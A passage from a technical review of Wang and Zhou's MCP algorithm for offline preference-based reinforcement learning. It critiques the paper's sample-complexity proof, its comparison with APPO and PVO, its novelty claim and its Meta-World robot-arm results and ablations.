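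κ · r_max · √(log(𝒩/δ)/N) + r_max · H · M_P · √(log(𝒩_P/δ)/N).

The paper calls this safe policy improvement. The learned policy can still be worse than the logging policy, but by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N if M_P stays bounded.

For a shortfall of at most ε · r_max, the theorem requires a number of labelled pairs of order

κ² C_R² log(𝒩/δ)/ε² + H² (C_D + M_P)² log(𝒩_P/δ)/ε².

Wang and Zhou describe this as the same order as FREEHAND's requirement, but the two match only in their dependence on ε, not in their dependence on coverage. FREEHAND's coefficient C_r is at most the square root of trajectory coverage, while C_R can be of the same order as trajectory coverage. In the example with twenty coin-flip actions and an unrestricted reward class, C_r² is about 524,000 and C_R² is about 275 billion.

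### Rewards that need memory

The theorem allows trajectory-wise rewards and bounds MCP's shortfall against any history-dependent policy that the log covers. It can't be right in that generality, because step 2 produces only Markov policies. In the earlier example where the policy has to name its starting state, a policy with memory earns 1, while every Markov policy, and any mixture of them, earns 1/2. A log of random actions covers every policy in this problem, so the bound goes to zero as the data and rounds increase, but MCP's shortfall stays at 1/2.

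The policy-update argument does work for additive rewards. One could also put the history into the state, but then step coverage becomes trajectory coverage.

### Where M_P comes from

M_P can be large even when the log covers the target policy well. MCP's first policy is uniformly random whatever the log contains, so it takes actions that the logging policy avoided. In the hospital example, it uses treatment B half the time, while B makes up one record in 1,001. The pessimistic model is wrong about B because errors on so few records barely worsen its fit to the log. If B's true recovery probability is 0.5 and the fit for A is exact, M_P is at least about 500, while C_D for the policy of always using A is 1.001. If B never appeared in the log, M_P could be infinite.

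Wang and Zhou remark that M_P shows that the path of the policy updates matters. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a condition that would keep M_P small. But the hospital example suggests that M_P may reflect the proof more than the algorithm, since MCP prefers A there even though M_P is large.

The proof starts from the fact that r_t and P_t minimise the objective in step 1, so they do at least as well on it as the true models:

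D(π_t; r_t, P_t) + λ₁E₁(r_t) + λ₂E₂(P_t) ≤ D(π_t; r⋆, P⋆) + λ₁E₁(r⋆) + λ₂E₂(P⋆).

Wang and Zhou then drop the two penalties on the left. This is valid because the penalties are never negative, but it discards the only direct information about how far r_t and P_t are from the fitted models. The appendix has to recover that information in two other ways, both of which have problems.

For the dynamics, it bounds an error of the fitted model P̂ using M_P, which is defined for the pessimistic models P_t. For the reward, it cites a lemma of Zhan and colleagues as if every reward in the class were accurate on the logged pairs, but they prove this only for rewards in the confidence set. That accuracy can't hold for the whole class, which may contain a reward that ranks every pair backwards, and MCP doesn't require r_t to be in a confidence set.

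Keeping the penalties appears to solve both problems. The amount by which r_t misjudges the target, beyond the error already in r̂, is at most C_R times the distance between r_t and r̂ on logged pairs. If λ₁ is at least C_R, the penalty on r_t cancels this amount. The dynamics work the same way if λ₂ is at least r_max · C_D. Only the errors of the two fitted models remain, together with sampling error and the cost of gradual updates. For additive rewards, the shortfall from the data is then of order

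(κ + r_max) · C_R · √(log(𝒩/δ)/N) + r_max · H · C_D · √(log(𝒩_P/δ)/N),

with no M_P. APPO's proof uses its own penalty in this way. In the hospital example, the condition λ₂ ≥ r_max · C_D is the threshold of about 1 found above.

The repair needs one change to the algorithm, which is to make E₂ compare the two models' complete next-state distributions. As written, E₂ compares them only at the next state that occurred, while the proof treats it as a distance between complete distributions. Suppose P̂ gives 1,000 next states a probability of 0.001 each, and P gives 500 of them a probability of 0.002 each. The total variation distance is 0.5, but the two probabilities differ by only 0.001 at any observed next state, so the penalty would barely reflect the difference between the models. Comparing complete distributions requires the computation that Zhan and colleagues avoided by using the likelihood.

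### The comparison with APPO

Wang and Zhou compare their 1/ε² rate with 1/ε⁴ for APPO. But in APPO only the number of unlabelled pairs grows as 1/ε⁴, and labels are usually the expensive part, so the practical advantage is smaller than the comparison suggests. Wang and Zhou also say that APPO's result applies only to finite classes, but *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that a standard covering argument extends it to infinite ones.

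MCP has an advantage over APPO in the amount of unlabelled data it requires. APPO's requirement grows with the number of rounds because its penalty depends on the current policy, whereas MCP's two penalties don't depend on it. For a horizon of 25 and a shortfall of a tenth of r_max, MCP's leading factor is H²/ε² = 62,500, compared with 98 billion for APPO. MCP's factor is multiplied by (C_D + M_P)², or by C_D² with the repaired proof.

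### Is it the first tractable method?

Wang and Zhou claim that, to their knowledge, MCP is the first provably sample-efficient and tractable algorithm for this problem that needs only partial coverage and no knowledge of the dynamics. The claim also appears in the abstract on the conference's page, which lists the paper as *Toward Conservative Planning from Preferences in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

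The claim as worded is too broad, because APPO also learns the dynamics from the log and needs coverage of the optimal policy only. Wang and Zhou's comparison table lists APPO as having partial coverage, a guarantee and a tractable implementation, but with "known transition dynamics/value function realizability" as an extra requirement. The known-dynamics requirement applies only to APPO-rollout. APPO does require value function realizability, which MCP avoids. A defensible claim would be that MCP is the first such method without a critic class, provided that the proof is repaired. PVO, which Kang and Oh presented at the same conference, also achieves 1/ε², but its theorem requires the log to cover every greedy policy.

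MCP replaces FREEHAND's max-min problem with a substantially simpler procedure: it solves a sequence of minimisations, each for a fixed policy, and updates the policy by a formula. On one graphics card, 100,000 training steps took 33.5 minutes, compared with 36.8 for APPO and 22.7 for the two-stage method. But the theorem assumes that every minimisation finds the best reward and dynamics in their classes. With neural networks the problem is non-convex, and changing the dynamics also changes the simulated trajectories on which the objective depends. Uehara and Sun left the theory of approximate planning against a worst-case model as an open problem in 2021, and Wang and Zhou do not solve it.

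The penalty weights are also hard to set. The theorem sets λ₁ in proportion to C_R and λ₂ in proportion to r_max · √(C_D · M_P), and the learner knows none of these quantities. Choosing λ₂ is also circular, because M_P depends on the policies that a run produces, and those depend on λ₂. The repaired proof removes the circularity but still needs upper bounds on C_R and C_D. Overestimating these is safe but requires more data. Weights ten times too large make the bound about ten times larger, so the same guarantee takes about a hundred times as much data.

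### Dynamics with known structure

Known structure in the dynamics reduces the coverage that MCP needs, as in the work of Uehara and Sun. In a factored model, each part of the state depends only on the action and a few "parent" parts, so the log has to cover each group of parents rather than every complete state.

Suppose a building has eight rooms, each warm or cold, and two heating settings. A room's next temperature depends on the setting, the room itself and one neighbour. The target policy keeps all eight rooms warm. In the log, each room is warm half the time, independently of the others, and both policies use the settings equally often in every state. All eight rooms are warm in only one logged state in 256, so the ratio for complete states is 256. Any two rooms are both warm in a quarter of the log, so the ratio for a pair is 4. Wang and Zhou's factored coefficient is the average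 squared ratio over the log, which is also 4 because the ratio is 4 in a quarter of the log and 0 elsewhere. A factored table is also smaller, with 8 × 2 × 2³ = 128 entries compared with 131,072 for a table of complete states.

The other case is the kernelized nonlinear regulator, a model used in robotics. The next state is Wφ(s, a) plus Gaussian noise, where φ is a known list of features and W is an unknown matrix. Coverage depends on how much the features vary in each direction, and the log may not need to contain the target's actions. For example, if a car's change in speed is W times the throttle, a log that contains only a throttle of 0.5 still determines W. For a target that always uses a throttle of 1, the coverage coefficient is 1²/0.5² = 4, although the ratio of action probabilities is infinite. The bound also depends on the number of directions in which the logged features vary,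 not on the length of the list, so the list can be infinite.

Both results keep a version of M_P. They also leave the label term almost unchanged, because knowing how rooms warm up gives little information about which temperatures the judge prefers. When κ · C_R dominates the bound, as it often does, structured dynamics only slightly reduce the number of labels needed.

### Results on the robot-arm tasks

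Wang and Zhou tested MCP on the same eight Meta-World tasks and medium-replay data as APPO and PVO. They describe the labels as real human feedback, but their appendix shows that the labels come from the same kind of reward-based script as in the earlier tests.

The table compares MCP's success rates, in percent, with published results for APPO, the two-stage method and three other methods. Preference Transformer fits a reward that can depend on earlier steps, inverse preference learning (IPL) trains a critic on the preference labels without a separate reward, and DPPO trains a policy directly on the labels. Standard deviations are over three runs for MCP and generally five for APPO and the two-stage method.

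| Task | MCP, 500 labels | Best other, 500 labels | MCP, 1,000 labels | Best other, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 56 ± 14 | APPO, 54 ± 14 | 63 ± 18 | APPO, 59 ± 19 |
| Button-press, with wall | 65 ± 11 | APPO, 64 ± 21 | 70 ± 15 | APPO, 63 ± 18 |
| Sweep-into | 33 ± 5 | IPL, 32 ± 7 | 34 ± 3 | IPL, 30 ± 8 |
| Drawer-open | 99 ± 1 | Two-stage, 98 ± 2 | 99 ± 0 | APPO, 99 ± 3 |
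| Lever-pull | 80 ± 3 | Preference Transformer, 82 ± 23 | 83 ± 6 | Two-stage, 89 ± 4 |
| Dial-turn | 39 ± 8 | APPO, 81 ± 4 | 48 ± 6 | APPO, 81 ± 7 |
| Box-close | 7 ± 4 | Two-stage, 29 ± 13 | 11 ± 6 | APPO, 34 ± 18 |
| Sweep | 11 ± 10 | Two-stage, 87 ± 7 | 21 ± 12 | Two-stage, 88 ± 8 |

MCP came first on four tasks at both label counts, but never by more than the spread between runs. It lost by much more on dial-turn, box-close and sweep. Wang and Zhou say that MCP has the best mean performance. It does have a better average rank than APPO (2.25 against 2.81), but its average success rate is lower. MCP's success rate averaged 49 with 500 labels and 54 with 1,000, while APPO's averaged 54 and 56. MCP's averages are also below those of PVO and the retuned two-stage method in Kang and Oh's tests.

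MCP did better on two simulated bodies with many joints, for which Wang and Zhou built new datasets. Its return on the humanoid was 1,731, compared with 1,586 for the two-stage method and 1,365 for APPO. On the four-legged "ant" it was 2,214, compared with 1,941 and 1,638. Each figure is an average of three runs, with no reported spread.

#### Ablations and tuning

On lever-pull with 1,000 labels, MCP made little progress without either penalty, as expected, because a reward model with no penalty can ignore the labels completely. The result shows that the models need to stay close to the data, but not that pessimism helps. Removing the reference value made training unstable, and a version with a critic improved at first and then got worse.

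Raising the weights, which keeps the models closer to their fitted versions, gives better evidence for pessimism. On drawer-open, success fell from 99 to 86 when λ₁ rose from 1 to 10, and to 80 when λ₂ rose from 0.03 to 1. The spread at these high weights was 10 to 15 points, so three runs give only rough estimates.

Wang and Zhou conclude from the same tests that MCP isn't very sensitive to its weights. On sweep-into, however, success ranged from 20 to 34 as λ₁ varied, and from 21 to 34 as λ₂ varied. The best values from these tests appear in the main results, and according to the appendix, the weights need adjusting for each dataset. APPO used a single weight for all eight tasks, so the comparison somewhat favours MCP.

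The tested program also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It returns the last policy instead of a mixture, and it adds a term that keeps the policy's actions close to logged ones, which is a separate source of caution. With the listed settings, it also compares the reward of about two simulated steps with that of five logged steps. The purpose of subtracting a reference is to cancel any constant added to every step's reward, but the constant doesn't cancel when the numbers of steps differ.
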